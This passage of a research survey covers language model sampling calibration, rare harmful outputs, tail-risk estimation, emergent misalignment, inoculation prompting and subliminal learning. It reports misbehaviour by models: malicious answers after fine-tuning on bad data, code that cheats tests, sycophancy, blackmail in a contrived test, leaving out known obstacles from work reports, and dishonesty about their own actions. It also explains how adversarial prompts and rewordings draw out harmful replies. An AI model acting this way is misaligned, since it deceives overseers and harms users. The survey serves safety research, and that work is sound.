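Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about late changes of direction. They cut off a reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token, sampled new continuations, and found that accuracy dropped substantially. They take this as a sign that the model was already committed to a path. That is hard to accept because, by the chain rule, a new continuation of a sampled opening is just another sample from the model. If the settings are the same and the openings are not selected, average accuracy should not change,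 so something else about the test probably contributed to the drop.

### The loss of variety

Narrow distributions help when a question has one right answer. On a set of science and mathematics questions, Yang and colleagues switched from the usual sampling settings to plain sampling at temperature 1. The tuned Llama-3-70B's score fell only from 78.5 to 75.9 percent, while the base version's fell from 78.0 to 63.5. Smaller tuned models were less stable, and the score of one with 8 billion parameters fell from 63.0 to 50.5.

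The drawback appears when someone wants many different replies to one prompt. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, asked the base and chat versions of Llama-2 to invent customers who review a coffee machine. The chat model kept reusing a few names, such as Emily and Samantha, while the base model used a much wider range. The chat model also continued "Grace Hopper was" with only a few descriptions of the computer scientist. When Mohammadi pushed the text away from the model's usual phrasing, the model returned to it. A company that used the chat model's invented customers to predict how real ones would react would underestimate how much people differ.

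Raising the temperature is a poor remedy because it makes unsuitable tokens more likely along with suitable ones. It also can't correct a distribution that favours the wrong outcomes. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. For most kinds of distribution they tried, the same model could still name the distribution and its parameters correctly for at least 90 percent of prompts.

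### Training a model to sample from a stated distribution

Ordinary rewards score one reply at a time, but when a model is asked to flip a coin, only the rate of heads over many flips can match the request. Two papers from 2026 describe training models on such rates.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning on requests for one random number from a named distribution. In one version, they drew many numbers from the distribution and used them as example replies. In the other, they calculated the correct next-token distribution at each step. For example, if the request is for a whole number from 1 to 12, all equally likely, and each digit is a token, the first token should be "1" with probability 4/12, because four of the twelve numbers start with "1". Each digit from 2 to 9 should have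 probability 1/12. After a "1", the end marker and the digits 0, 1 and 2 should each have probability 1/4.

Across 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, both versions typically reduced the distance between the samples and the target by a factor of two to four, including for kinds of distribution absent from the training data. The effect also carried over to requests such as naming a random city. Before training on next-token targets, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 put 90 percent of its first-token probability on 3.5 tokens on average. Afterwards it spread that 90 percent over 536 tokens, and the proportion of distinct answers in 100 samples rose from 10.9 to 49.1 percent.

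More varied first tokens did not always mean more varied replies. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the number of likely first tokens tripled, yet the share of different answers halved. GPT-OSS-20B gave more varied answers to open-ended prompts but scored lower on a measure that combines variety with quality. Many models became worse at school-level arithmetic problems, perhaps because the training rewarded short answers without reasoning.

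Arabi and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each sampled reply's reward. A single score for how well the whole group matches the target would be the same for every reply, so the subtraction would leave nothing to learn from. They therefore gave each reply its own reward:

reward = 2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other replies with that outcome)

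Suppose a model simulating a fair coin flip produces heads in 48 of 64 samples. For each heads, 47 of the other 63 samples are also heads, so its reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0.746) = −0.49. Each tails gets a reward of 2 × (0.5 − 0.238) = 0.52. Training therefore makes tails more likely until the two outcomes are equally likely.

After this training, the model gave the rare heads in the earlier example a probability of 0.041, which is still eight times too high but far closer to the target than 0.678. The table shows results for 100 distributions of kinds that were not in the training. Error is half the sum of the absolute differences between sampled and target probabilities, minus the error a perfect sampler would have by chance.

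| Method | Median error | Knowledge test | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for each outcome | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The method did better on requests closer to practical use. Arabi and colleagues also trained the model on coloured balls drawn from urns and on survey answers from different countries, with the proportions stated in the prompt. This removed 80 to 92 percent of the error on new prompts of the same kinds, and 61 to 72 percent on book preferences, which the training did not include. Knowledge scores fell by 2.1 points in that case.

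Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that when a user can write down the distribution, a random number generator is exact and takes almost no compute. Training is more useful where nobody can list the valid outputs, as with invented customers or story openings. Their results on open-ended prompts suggest that training can help there, though it somewhat weakens other abilities. Arabi and colleagues use a reward that needs a finite list of outcomes, and they leave extending it to free text for future work.

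## Why unlikely outputs still occur

Fine-tuning can make a bad reply very unlikely without making it impossible. A popular model writes so many replies that rare ones still turn up. Training on the model's own samples has little effect on outputs that it almost never samples. Bad replies can also be rare on average but quite likely after certain prompts.

### Rare failures at scale

A model that fails once in a million replies will fail about 1,000 times in a billion. In general, if each of n independent replies has a probability p of being bad,

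expected number of bad replies = n × p

P(at least one bad reply) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p of a bad reply is one in a million, a million replies will contain one bad reply on average and have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. For five million replies, that chance rises to 99.3 percent. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day.

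How much a rare failure matters depends on what it is. Hardly anyone would notice a thousand rude replies among a billion, but a single set of working instructions for a weapon could lead to deaths. Rare failures also add up within one long task. If an agent takes 1,000 actions per task and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, about 9.5 percent of its tasks will include at least one such failure.

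Tests before release are small compared with deployment. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). If 1,000 samples contain no bad reply, the true rate could still be 0.3 percent, because a model with that rate would pass such a test 5 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million samples with no bad reply.

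Angell and colleagues measured how much a small test can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without disguising them. For each request, they generated one reply by greedy decoding and 10,000 replies at a temperature of 1, and a judge model scored every reply for harm.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
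|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. The judge may have wrongly flagged some replies as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63 percent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on that model's replies.

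Models with the same average failure rate of one in a million can also differ in how the risk is spread across prompts. Every prompt might carry the same risk, or one prompt in a million might produce a bad reply every time while the rest are safe. Either way, a billion queries produce about 1,000 failures. But if the risk is concentrated in a few prompts, anyone who finds one of them can get the bad reply at will.

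### Why training stops correcting rare outputs

Reinforcement learning directly penalises only the bad replies that the model samples, so it corrects them less often as they become rarer. Suppose a model has only two possible replies, a good one with a reward of 0 and a bad one with a reward of −1, and training can change both logits freely. If the bad reply has probability p, an average step of size 1 lowers its log-odds by 2p(1 − p). While p is small, 1/p therefore grows by about 2 per step, and each tenfold reduction in p takes ten times as many steps as the one before. If every step instead applied the full penalty to the bad reply, whether or not the model sampled it, each tenfold reduction would take the same number of steps.

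| Change in the bad reply's probability | Steps when training samples from the model | Steps when training always penalises the bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 450 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 4,500 | 1.2 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 45,000 | 1.2 |
| 0.001% to 0.0001% | 450,000 | 1.2 |

Real training steps are much smaller, and a real network also generalises from the bad replies it samples to similar ones. The calculation still explains why progress can slow so much even when the reward is perfectly accurate. The slowdown is hard to see in the average reward, which can rise by at most 0.001 once the bad reply's probability has fallen to 0.1 percent.

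Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, proposed a method called RePULSe that keeps finding bad replies as they become rare. It trains a second model to write them. With p(y) for the current probability of reply y and r(y) for its reward, the second model aims at the distribution

target(y) = p(y) × exp(−b × r(y)) / Z

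where b sets how strongly the target favours low rewards and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the formula for the best tuned distribution with the sign of the reward reversed and the current model in place of the starting one. In the example tree, tuning left 0.5 percent of replies bad, with a reward of −3 each. At b = 2, the target multiplies their weight by exp(6) = 403, so they make up about 67 percent of it.

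The factor p(y) keeps the search on bad replies that the main model might write. The second model should cover as many kinds of bad reply as possible, so it learns by minimising KL(target, second model), which is large when the second model gives too little probability to replies that are likely under the target. At each step, the program reweights the second model's samples to bring them closer to the target and lowers their probability under the main model. Ordinary reward training continues alongside, because lowering the probability of some replies doesn't determine which others become more likely.

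Zhao and colleagues first tested this where they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs instead of estimating it. They used DistilGPT2, a small model, with the single prompt "This man is a" and at most two further tokens. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a hand-picked list, mostly swear words. The total is

P(bad) = P(first token is bad) + sum over other first tokens w of P(w) × P(second token is bad | w)

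which means running the network about 50,000 times, once for each possible first token that isn't bad. Two standard reinforcement learning methods quickly reduced this probability and then made little further progress. With RePULSe it kept falling, to a much lower final level, while the average reward was almost the same for all methods. The calculation covers only the words on the list, so it does not measure insults made of ordinary words.

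The larger tests used a model with 135 million parameters that wrote up to 20 tokens and one with 1 billion parameters that wrote up to 100. Both trained on 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke bad replies, with a KL penalty in the reward. A reply counted as bad if its reward fell below a strict threshold. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples. Because RePULSe needs samples from two models, it made half as many updates to the main model. It still gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad replies, although for the smaller model the advantage appeared only where bad replies were already rare. It also did better than a version that applied the same penalty to samples from the main model, which suggests the benefit came from the search for bad replies and not from the penalty alone.

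RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack, though that test used only ten prompts. The larger tests were still far too small to measure one-in-a-million rates. For the 1-billion-parameter model, each trained copy wrote 10,000 replies to held-out prompts, too few to estimate a rate far below one in 10,000. Training and evaluation also used the same reward model, so a harmful reply that it scored highly would have gone undetected in both.

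Zhao and colleagues describe several limits of their work. Their experiments used fairly strong KL penalties, under which the models had nearly finished improving, so RePULSe lost little by making half as many updates. With weaker penalties, RePULSe still beat the other methods after two passes through the data, but did far worse than those methods did after four. The second model may also fail to find new kinds of bad reply when the main model is large or already well trained. A capable second model would be dangerous if someone stole or released it, because it is trained to produce harmful text.

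### How context can make a rare behaviour likely

A behaviour that is rare on average can be common after certain prompts, because a model treats earlier text as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this into a theorem within a framework that they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. It rests on four premises:

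1. For a given kind of behaviour, such as politeness, every sentence has a true score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).
2. The model's distribution is a mixture of a bad component with weight a and a good component with weight 1 − a.
3. Text written by the bad component keeps giving evidence for that component. On average, each further sentence adds more than β nats, where a nat is a unit of evidence that multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.
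4. The bad component's average score is at most γ, which is a negative number.

The conclusion is that, for any positive a, some prompt brings the model's average score as close to γ as an attacker likes, or below it. The prompt consists of text typical of the bad component, and the proof uses the same updating of odds as the example of the careless coder:

odds of the bad component = a / (1 − a) × P(prompt | bad component) / P(prompt | good component)

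After n sentences from the bad component, the logarithm of the last fraction is on average at least nβ, so the odds are even when nβ reaches ln[(1 − a)/a]. If a is one in a million, this threshold is 13.8 nats. If each sentence provides 2 nats, about as much evidence as one bug gave about the coder, seven sentences are enough.

| Sentences | Evidence in nats | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
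| 0 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 55% |
| 10 | 20 | 99.8% |

The required length depends on the logarithm of a, so making the bad component much rarer adds only a few sentences. Reaching even odds takes seven sentences when a is one in a million and eleven when it is one in a billion. Similarly, if a protective system prompt cuts the odds of the bad component by a factor of 1,000, an attacker needs only three or four more sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove a version of this result under an extra assumption that limits how much the evidence from a sentence can vary. They also prove that a user can shift a model gradually over a conversation, and that generating several replies and choosing the best one does not guarantee safety.

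Wolf and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that each sentence can be scored without its context. This assumption fits insults better than harm that builds up over a long reply.

Any distribution can be divided into a worse part and a better part, but the mixture premise also requires the bad component to stay bad however long the text becomes. Suppose this component writes only bad sentences and has a weight of one in a million. The model must then have at least a one-in-a-million chance of writing any number of bad sentences in a row. A model that follows a bad sentence with another only 1 percent of the time, whatever came before, has at most a one-in-100-million chance of writing five in a row, so it cannot contain such a component.

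The theorem applies to models in which bad behaviour, once started, tends to continue. It therefore doesn't follow just from softmax giving every text some probability. Training a model to recover partway through a harmful reply, as Qi and colleagues did, weakens the tendency to continue.

The premise about evidence is also open to doubt, because later sentences may repeat evidence from earlier ones. Suppose the first sentence gives 2 nats and each further one gives half as much as the one before. The total never exceeds 4 nats, which raises a weight of one in a million to only 55 in a million. Conversely, safety training might make each bad sentence stronger evidence, because a well-trained good component would almost never produce one. Suppose training lowers a from 1 percent to one in a million and raises β from 0.5 to 2. Bad behaviour without a prompt becomes far rarer, but the prompt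 length needed for even odds falls from ten sentences to seven. Wolf and colleagues report preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human preferences increases β in Llama models, and leave the question to further work.

The last premise requires the bad component to be bad on average, which is stricter than being slightly worse than the rest. If γ is close to zero, the theorem guarantees only a mildly bad model. The theorem also doesn't imply that the model's harmful outputs would be accurate. A component that produces instructions for something dangerous but gets the chemistry wrong might still count as badly behaved.

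Even when all four premises hold, the theorem proves only that a suitable prompt exists, and ordinary users may never send one. It also applies only to the model's own distribution. A separate program that blocks prompts or withholds replies can give some outputs a probability of exactly zero, although such programs also make mistakes.

Context can have a large effect even when nobody supplies text from a bad component. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. A test that uses only one wording per request can miss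 these differences.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Developers can estimate a failure rate without waiting for the failure to occur. Jones and colleagues start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries might both produce refusals in a test even though this probability is one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those.

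Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. It approximates the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose a test with 1,000 queries gives Q(100) as one in a million and Q(1,000) as one in 100,000. The negative natural logarithms are 13.8 and 11.5, a ratio of 0.83. Multiplying 11.5 by this ratio gives a forecast of −log Q(10,000), and each further multiplication gives the forecast for ten times as many queries.

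| Number of queries | −ln Q(n) | Estimated probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 0.007% |
| 100,000 | 8.0 | 0.034% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.7 | 0.13% |

Researchers fit the relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The same fit can be used to estimate how many queries exceed a given danger level, or the chance that at least one of n replies goes wrong. That chance can be high even when no single query is very risky.

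They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which takes a single run of the network. From tests with 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent were.

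The extrapolation's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If the 72 percent figure covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve for the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extrapolation. Before a release, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

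The probability of one fixed sentence is only a small part of a behaviour's probability. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts did well, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and were correct in 75 percent of cases about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half. The researchers also tested whether any system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, would make the model choose to seek power or avoid shutdown. The forecasts' average error was 5 percentage points, but the questions were multiple choice, so the answers may not reflect how a model acts in real work.

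Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from a test to billions of uses is a much larger increase. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt to what the model refuses. A developer can partly address this mismatch by testing on real usage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour from simulated deployment on internal traffic from Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent.

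Angell and colleagues tackled the cost of measuring each query's probability. Instead of sampling from the model under test, they sample from a deliberately unsafe copy of it and correct for the difference, a technique called importance sampling. If k replies x₁ to x_k come from the unsafe copy,

estimated probability = (1/k) × sum over i of [p_model(xᵢ) / p_copy(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Suppose that harmful replies have a total probability of one in 10,000 under the real model and one half under the copy, and that each is 5,000 times as likely under the copy. Of 500 samples, about 250 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000, so the estimate is 250 / 5,000 / 500 = 0.0001, as it should be. With 500 samples from the real model, the chance of seeing even one harmful reply would be 5 percent.

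The ratios are never that uniform. A reply's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. If the copy gives each token 1 percent more probability than the model does, the ratio for a 200-token reply is off by a factor of 7. A few samples with very large ratios can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the copy's next-token distribution with the model's, and by using the copy to generate only the opening and the model for the rest, so that every later token has a ratio of 1. Limiting the copy to the opening works because the first few tokens often determine whether a reply is harmful.

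On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 samples of the copy mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 samples of the real model. The method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. It also worked for false statements and excessive agreement with the user in response to harmless questions, and helped most when these were rare.

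These checks are weak for the rarest outputs. A reply with a probability of one in a million will usually not appear in 10,000 direct samples, and the comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found no harm. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, too low to confirm by direct sampling. If the real model fails in a way that the unsafe copy almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error won't be visible in the samples. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning.

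Angell and colleagues then combined their estimates with the kind of forecast that Jones and colleagues make. Using 30 percent of the 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the chance that the riskiest of the rest would exceed various levels of risk. This was easier than forecasting a model's behavior after release, because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups and the second group was only about twice as large as the first.

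Some failures are common enough for a developer's ordinary tests to find. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it did worse than its predecessor at being honest about its own actions and staying within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work.

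## What a model infers from its fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning examples cover a tiny share of the prompts a model will later receive. Its behaviour on the rest depends on how training on one text changes its response to another.

### Smoothing, characters and teachers

The simplest account of how a model generalises from its fine-tuning examples is smoothing, in which training changes the replies to similar prompts by similar amounts. Suppose a network turns each prompt x into a list of numbers h(x), and computes the log-odds of some behaviour as the dot product of h(x) and a list of parameters w. A training step on x adds a multiple of h(x) to w, which shifts the log-odds for another prompt x′ in proportion to h(x)·h(x′).

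If training on a set of near-identical coding prompts raises the log-odds of a security flaw by 6 on those prompts, it raises them by 5.4 on a prompt that is 90 percent as similar to them as they are to each other, and by 0.6 on one that is 10 percent as similar. If the flaw had a 1 percent probability on every prompt before training, its probability rises to 80 percent on the training prompts, 69 percent on the similar prompt and 1.8 percent on the dissimilar one. Similarity here is measured between the network's lists of numbers for the prompts, so a reader can't judge it from the text.

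In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a different account that builds on Janus's view of base models as simulators to explain chat assistants. They hold that later training selects and refines one of the simulated characters, the Assistant. In their account, each example is evidence about what sort of character would write that reply to that prompt.

Suppose the Assistant could be careful, careless or malicious, with starting probabilities of 98, 1.9 and 0.1 percent. When nobody asks for a vulnerability, these characters write insecure code 1, 40 and 90 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities after a run of insecure replies.

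| Insecure replies | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 53.6% | 41.5% | 4.9% |
| 5 | Near 0% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| 10 | Near 0% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

If only the malicious character gives harmful answers to unrelated questions, and does so 30 percent of the time, five examples of insecure code raise the rate of such answers from 0.03 percent to 22.6 percent. This result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If careless characters also wrote insecure code 90 percent of the time, they would stay 19 times as probable as malicious ones, and training would produce an incompetent assistant instead of a hostile one.

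The remaining account concerns the teacher, the model that wrote the example replies. Even when those replies have nothing to do with the teacher's traits, they may carry the traits in details that no reader would notice. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

| Account | Where a behaviour should spread | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | To prompts that the network represents in a similar way | Good replies to those prompts |
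| Inferred character | To whatever else such a character would do | Examples or context that point to a different character |
| Teacher's traits | To whatever the teacher tends to do, on any topic | A teacher without the trait |

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by expressing a wish to harm people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

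*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

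Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, unlike training on the correct answers. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing safety training.

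Rates of misalignment vary widely between experiments. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and co-authors in which models with 14 billion parameters gave coherent but misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. Mixing in good data reduces the effect, but the amount needed depends on the kind of data. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, while for code the threshold was 75 percent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models whose fine-tuning data was half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18 percent.

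Several findings favour the inferred-character account. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Some of the other influential features were related to sarcasm, so the bad examples may fit several kinds of character.

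The researchers also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, using a judge that rewarded wrong answers. No teacher wrote replies in that experiment, so a teacher's hidden traits can't explain the misalignment. A reasoning model trained this way sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

Other evidence fits less well with the idea that the model adopts a single new character. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), emergently misaligned models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, which a thoroughly malicious character would presumably grant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions drew more misaligned answers than others. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.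 Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for training prompts and test questions.

Smoothing would produce this pattern if the network represents bad code and bad life advice as more alike than a reader would expect. The two accounts may therefore describe the same process. Many prompts can share a "toxic persona" direction inside the network, so fine-tuning that changes the response to one of them would also change the responses to the others.

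The misalignment in these experiments is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model they had trained on insecure code again, on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5 percent, as one would expect if good advice on any subject is evidence of a better character. But after longer training of this kind, the model given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code. Either kind of data reduced the general misbehaviour, but reducing the original habit of writing insecure code required examples closer to it.

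### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

Context can change what an example implies. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same insecure code does not cause broad misalignment if the prompts explicitly ask for it. With such prompts, all three characters in the worked example would comply at about the same rate, so the replies would barely change their relative probabilities.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method in *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, keeps the replies unchanged, and leaves the request out when using the model. They tested the method in four settings where supervised fine-tuning examples combined a useful skill with an unwanted behaviour.

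| Useful skill | Bad habit in the examples | Request added during training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that fails on other inputs |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for any review that mentions ambience | Rate those reviews higher |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Always telling the user they are right | Treat the user's answer as correct |
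| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Insults | Write a mean reply |

With suitable wording, the method reduced the bad habit in all four settings and mostly preserved the skill. Every training solution in the coding test cheated, but with two of the four requests, Qwen-2-7B still wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, probably because it learned to follow instructions and write valid Python. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts doesn't explain the benefit on its own.

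The size of the training steps may be part of the explanation, because training pushes less on a token that is already probable. If the request raises the probability of a cheating solution's key token from 0.05 to 0.90, the push on its logit shrinks from 0.95 to 0.10, so there is less change to carry over to other prompts. This would explain why requests that brought out more of the behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases.

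This can't be the whole explanation, because the requests worked even though none of them made the untrained Qwen model cheat. During training, the model may have learned to associate cheating with the request. The request would then work like the "bad" marker that Korbak and colleagues put before toxic sentences, by tying the behaviour to a particular context. Anyone who includes the request in a prompt could presumably still get the model to cheat.

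The effect also depends on the exact wording. In the divisor test, a request to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked, but changing "behave" to "respond" made it much less effective. On examples without the bad habit, inoculation prompts did not significantly harm the skills, though the Reddit model became worse at following instructions. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found that inoculation suppressed traits they had deliberately added to training data, but did not consistently help with a preference dataset that weakened refusals.

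### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is a clear case of a trait spreading through unrelated text. In the original experiments, Cloud et al. (2025) gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

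Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined when this happens. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction. For a grid of parameters W₀, the new grid is

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million parameters, while a correction of rank r = 8 has 65,536.

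The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters. For one Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent at rank 32, but only to 22.0 percent at rank 256. A very small correction may not be able to reproduce the teacher's choice of digits, while a large one can reproduce it without affecting anything else. With an intermediate one, the easiest way to match the digits may be to change something that also affects the choice of animal. This resembles the DPO trials in which penalising "Never" also raised "Yes", because the network could not adjust the tokens independently.

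The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. The share was 50.4 percent when the test used the same system prompt as training, but 12.9 percent without a system prompt. Most of the effect came from changes to how the network processed the word "Qwen" in the system prompt.

These results make subliminal learning an unlikely general explanation for what models learn from their teachers. But the results mostly cover simple preferences in small open models. The original experiments also found the effect in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish the details of how it fine-tunes them.

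### Swapping and dropping a teacher's replies

In the study of date doubt mentioned earlier, Google DeepMind looked for the source of three traits that Gemini 3 Flash showed after supervised fine-tuning. The model doubted that the year was 2026, expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model family. They kept the prompts fixed and changed who wrote the replies.

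The student doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when trained on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It largely did neither when trained on the original Olmo replies, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It also avoided both traits when trained on replies from two other companies' models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Its distress, however, hardly depended on the teacher and fell when the prompts changed.

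The researchers then changed only the replies to the 734 prompts, out of 10,000, for which at least one of the two replies mentioned a date. The table shows how this affected date doubt. The last column gives the probability of a date-doubting character in an invented example explained below.

| Replies to the 734 date prompts | Replies to the other 9,266 | Date doubt after training | Invented example |
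|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present | Near 100% |
| Olmo | Gemini | Removed | 0.4% |
| Dropped | Gemini | Almost unchanged | 99.99% |
| Gemini | Olmo | Present | 99.6% |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts for which at least one reply involved role-play. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails in the test because it tends to play along with a scenario.

Swapping examples works when removing them doesn't, because the replacements give evidence against the trait. In the invented example, each Gemini reply to a date prompt gives 0.02 nats of evidence for a character that doubts the date, and each of its other replies gives 0.001. An Olmo reply gives the same amount of evidence against. The date replies contribute 14.7 nats in total and the rest 9.3. Dropping the date replies leaves 9.3 nats in favour of the trait, which is still close to certainty. Replacing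 them with Olmo replies turns 14.7 nats in favour into 14.7 against, for a total of −5.4.

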